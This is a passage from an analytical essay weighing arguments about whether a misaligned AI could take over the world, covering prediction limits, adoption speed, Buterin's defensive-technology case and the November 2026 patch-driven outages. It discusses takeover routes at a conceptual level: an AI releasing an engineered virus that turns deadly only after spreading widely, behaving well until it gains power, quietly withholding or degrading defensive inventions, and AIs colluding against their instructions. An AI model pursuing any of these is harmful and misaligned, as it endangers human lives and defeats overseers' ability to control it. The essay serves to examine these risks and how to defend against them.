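- To keep the error below 10 metres for all 50 years, the map would have to be accurate to about 10⁻¹⁴ metres, roughly the size of an atomic nucleus.
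- A map ten times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about three years.

Nobody could make such a map, and a cleverer reader would not improve a bad one.

Ball overstates one step, though, because an AI that has to calculate every stage may still get through the stages faster than nature does, as computers do when forecasters work out tomorrow's weather today. The missing detail in the map is harder to overcome. An AI might also not need an exact prediction. If it wanted a river in a particular valley, it could dig a canal, see where the water went and dig again. People control many things they can't predict in detail, including horses and economies, by acting, looking at the result and correcting.

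### Killing and ruling

The political writer Richard Hanania once cited the world's complexity as a reason to doubt AI takeover, but gave up the argument after readers replied. One pointed out that a person can drive from Los Angeles to New York without predicting what thousands of other drivers will do, just by heading north-east and avoiding the next crash. Another example was that the American president could kill millions of people with nuclear weapons without understanding anything about them. Hanania's summary of the replies was that killing is easier than control.

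Several of his readers thought an engineered virus would be enough, without the AI having to win elections or outwit generals. The virus could spread quietly and turn deadly only after infecting nearly everyone, which would avoid the usual problem that a virus that kills quickly has less time to spread.

Killing people would remove the need to predict politics, but Ricón's objection to an early plague applies here too, because the AI would still need people to run the power stations. A few robots might keep it going with solar panels and salvaged chips, but its survival would then depend entirely on those robots.

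Hanania kept a weaker version of his original argument, which he took from a debate between Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker argued that faster thinking doesn't make experiments run faster, and that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra assumption doubles the number of theories to check, a mind that works a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more assumptions, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

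That calculation applies to a mind that checks theories one by one, but a good scientist ignores nearly all of them. Pinker accepted that progress depends on the quality of the search as well as its speed. Hanania concluded that an AI would need something like research institutions to work out the best way to kill people, which would at least give people more time.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

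Thinking alone gets further in mathematics than in any other subject, and AI made great progress there in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous case. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Aaronson discusses OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even moderately good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are extremely hard to find. Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

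These results count against the view that human beings were already close to the limit of what reasoning can do. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is an especially awkward case for that view because it was itself a claim about a limit, and many researchers had assumed it and built other results on it. Experts' confidence about 3-SAT is a reason for caution when someone says that no intelligence could ever do a certain thing.

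It is hard to infer from an AI's success at formal proofs how well it would do at physical tasks, where feedback is often much slower. A computer can check a proof, a wrong attempt wastes little, and the AI can try again at once. Suppose an AI gets a result every minute, while a biologist has to wait two weeks for cells to grow for each result. The AI gets as many results in 26 minutes as the biologist gets in a year.

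Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This was one early round of tests, and it covered research done on computers, not physical work. Still, it suggests that the mathematics results don't carry over automatically, even to other kinds of thinking.

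Better laboratories could narrow the gap. Ball has promoted automated laboratories that run thousands of experiments in parallel, because he thinks good predictions are worth little until somebody tests them. Suppose a project needs 1,000 experiments that take a week each:

| How the experiments depend on one another | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Each one depends on the result of the one before | About 19 years |
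| Ten rounds of 100, each round depending on the last | 10 weeks |
| None depends on any other | 1 week |

An automated laboratory can cut 19 years of work to a few weeks, unless each experiment has to wait for the one before it. This is a problem for Ball's argument, because the laboratories he wants would speed up medicine but also remove one of the main obstacles he expects to stop a misaligned AI. That obstacle would remain only if people kept control of what the laboratories made.

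### From ability to power

The best-known case that the world will slow AI down is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so a normal technology can still have large effects. They distinguish new AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from the slow process of people changing how they work.

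"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent for slow adoption. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains still barely showed in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. The danger of mistakes causes another delay. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it had used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

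The essay's argument about takeover depends on a distinction between an AI's *capability*, or what it can do, and its *power*, or how much it can change the world around it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop capability from turning into power by making an AI prove itself on minor decisions before it gets important ones, limiting its access to what each task needs, and installing automatic cut-offs. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would never be allowed to run a factory.

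This is a sensible description of how careful organisations behave, but their caution works better against a clumsy AI than against one that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that second possibility as an engineering problem, and they expect AI to help detect deception as well as commit it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to have very limited access, so even a leading AI company can fail to restrict its agents.

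Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. They now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They also ask whether regulators could make the trials faster. They want resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm, to become central to AI safety, and call it the most neglected part.

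### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied to the original essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply says that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis tool, but 76 percent of doctors in one survey used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. After an update led the chatbot on Elon Musk's X to call itself "MechaHitler", the company withdrew the chatbot briefly and then brought it back.

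Both sides can be right about adoption, because the first users and the typical user may be decades apart. Suppose 100 organisations each take 20 years on average to adopt a new technology, and each is equally likely to do so at any time, whatever the others do. The average waits are then as follows:

| Organisation | Average time until it adopts |
|---|---|
| The 1st | About 10 weeks |
| The 10th | About 2 years |
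| The 50th | About 14 years |
| The 90th | About 45 years |

Which row of the table matters depends on what a dangerous AI would need. AI companies are expert users of AI and face little regulation, so they belong near the top, and one of them would be enough to speed up AI research a great deal. The AI Futures Project also counts politicians, their staff and the military as important users. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay, which is a large gap in an argument about who would hand power to AI. But an AI that had to manage without people would need robots in many mines, factories and power stations, and those industries are further down the table.

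The delays could also shrink. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that the personal computer took about 20 years to spread once it was useful for most jobs, and gives about ten years as a simple estimate for AI. He argues that AI could organise its own adoption. A company that installs computers has to hire technicians and security experts, but a sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself.

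The AI Futures Project also doubts that real-world learning has to be slow, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months and driving therefore can't need decades of practice. One reader objected that evolution gave people a great deal of the ability they use in driving, which an AI doesn't inherit. This explains why self-driving cars took so long, but it doesn't show that future AI will be equally slow, because an AI that already understood roads and objects might learn to drive quickly too.

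### If both sides have the new technology

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the fullest version of the claim about defences in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the worse ending of the AI 2027 scenario, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered diseases in mid-2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. But the same scenario has people curing cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put air filters and germ sensors in our buildings.

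This is the spherical cow objection applied to the technology base, and Buterin supports it with estimates for airborne disease. He guesses that better air could cut transmission fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects roughly 15 others where nobody is immune, so with these defences each case would lead to only about 0.8 new ones and the outbreak would die out.

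The result depends heavily on how widely people adopt the measures. If a fifth of infections would happen in places that lack them, each measles case would still infect at least three people in those places alone, and the disease would keep spreading. This is why Buterin says the plan must reach far beyond a small community of hobbyists. He expects the speed of progress in the *AI 2027* world to make that possible, and accepts that it would be much less realistic in ours.

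His defences against biological attack would fail without three other conditions:

- Local authorities run physical security, and they are not all puppets of the leading AI.
- The leading AI can't hack every country's defences at once.
- It doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

To counter manipulation, Buterin suggests giving people personal AI systems that work for them, starting with politicians and officials, so that anyone facing a brilliant manipulator has a nearly as brilliant adviser. He expects defenders to gain the advantage over hackers in the long run, because developers with the same bug-finding AI as the attackers can find bugs before releasing their software. He says that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't produce secure code for critical systems, then superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes.

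The mathematics results support him more directly here than they support claims about biology. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents took 24 days to turn a proof of about 15,000 pages into a form that a computer could check. Engineers can use similar methods to prove that a program does what its specification says. The specification can still be wrong, and an old power station's software may never have had one, but proofs on this scale would previously have been far too laborious.

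Buterin doesn't expect people to win such a war cleanly. He says his measures against disease don't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized killer drones. He wants a takeover attempt to have a high enough chance of at least partial failure that a powerful AI would rather not try. This could deter an AI with a comfortable position to lose, but not one whose makers were about to replace it.

### Who would build the defences?

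In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong thread about Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a real war would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defence. His main objection was that nobody in the scenario knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so a personal AI adviser might side with the manipulator.

Abram Demski added that all the defensive technology would come from AI, and that the best AIs in the scenario are allied. If an invention threatened their plans, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Another participant, Tom Davidson, wondered whether they could do this without being detected. He suggested asking the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence, asking human experts for theirs, and treating any good idea the AI had missed as a warning sign.

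Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the warning meant. If the public listed the ten best ways to stop an AI company from gaining too much power, the company would probably be doing none of them, and people would still argue about whether it was careless, busy or had bad intentions. Davidson's test is worth running anyway, but it would work only if the experts could recognise a good idea and the company acted on the answer.

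Yudkowsky asked the thread why, if defensive AI will always stay ahead, nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk people out of delusions they developed while talking to chatbots. This is a good challenge to the assumption that defences appear automatically. People often start building a defence only after the harm has occurred, and Buterin's proposals depend on somebody funding them first.

The length of the leader's advantage also matters. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the rest stays the same. If improvement is faster than exponential, a small lead grows. The worst case is a sudden discovery that only one side has.

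If ability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. A six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable if ability doubles every six months, 4 times as capable if it doubles every three months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Kokotajlo feared that defenders six months behind would lose. He would have worried less if several companies were within three months of one another, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to set a careful company back by more than that. Davidson replied that factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build, so six months might not matter much. In this case, the slowness of the physical world does help the defenders, provided they start building first.

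### The outages of November 2026

A recent episode shows that both sides use AI and that it is hard to install a defence quickly. In mid-November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose network fault stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the government and companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage and blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer.

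At least one case was indirectly connected to AI. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites all over the world, and organisations had hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart afterwards, including the NSA's.

The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in one month, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at a security company, said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change parts that everything else depends on. If each patch had one chance in a thousand of causing a serious outage, the chance of at least one outage would be about 6 percent with 60 patches and about 70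 percent with 1,200.

This gives Buterin's argument some support. Defenders used AI to find the flaws and repaired many of them before any known attack. Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official, thinks AI is more valuable to defenders than to attackers. But Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. Attackers have also learned to use AI to work out from a patch which flaw it repairs, so every organisation that delays installing the patch becomes an easier target.

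The defenders therefore face the same delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. AI now finds flaws quickly, but repairing one in thousands of banks and government offices means testing the patch with old equipment and taking important systems offline. An attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't finished the repair. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a longer version of the Reuters report, quotes Clayton's testimony to Congress that old systems are ageing much faster as technology improves.

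It would help if defenders were better at choosing which flaws to repair first. Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 (about 1.4 percent) of the 100,000 flaws publicly disclosed in 2026. If defenders could predict most of those, they could test the urgent patches properly and postpone many of the others. But an AI attacker might also exploit flaws that human criminals don't find profitable, so past attacks may be a poor guide to which flaws matter.

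### More to seize

New technology can also make a takeover easier. The AI in Ricón's scenario had to invent employees and hire people to do its physical work. In a more automated world, it could give orders to existing machines. One of Hanania's readers argued that the profit motive would lead industry and finance to make AI indispensable long before it was superintelligent, so a dangerous AI would start out connected to every important lever of power. Even Barak grants that extinction would be possible if all those systems turned malicious together.

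AI can already reach more of the world than it could in 2023. That year, the economist Noah Smith argued that language models could only talk to people, so they could destroy humanity only by persuading us to do it or teaching us how. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion), he says this was probably right about the models of the time, but he is now more worried. By 2026, AI agents were writing and running programs on real computer networks, sometimes without permission.

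Reliance on a few suppliers makes the problem worse. The Week's *Blackouts* describes how, in late 2025, a single file that unexpectedly doubled in size brought down the security company Cloudflare, and with it services from ChatGPT to the New Jersey transit authority's app. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together held about 60 percent of the cloud-computing market. If 100 power companies are split equally among five AI suppliers, one bad model reaches 20 of them, but it reaches all 100 if they share a supplier.

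Narayanan and Kapoor want many suppliers and widely available AI for this reason, and Buterin wants open technology to stop any single AI from getting too far ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that spreading powerful AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever appeared. The AI Futures Project argues that having many different AIs is no defence if all of them are misaligned. In its scenario, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal instead of opposing each other as instructed. So the case for spreading AI widely is strongest if at least some developers succeed at alignment.

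The two camps agree on one important point. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) says that people should not let AI control critical systems by itself, because alignment remains unsolved. The need to patch software quickly will make that rule harder to follow. Once AI can write reliable repairs, a bank that waits for a person to approve each one will stay exposed to attack for longer than a bank that doesn't. If most banks stopped waiting, the security of the financial system would depend on whether the AI that wrote the repairs was aligned.
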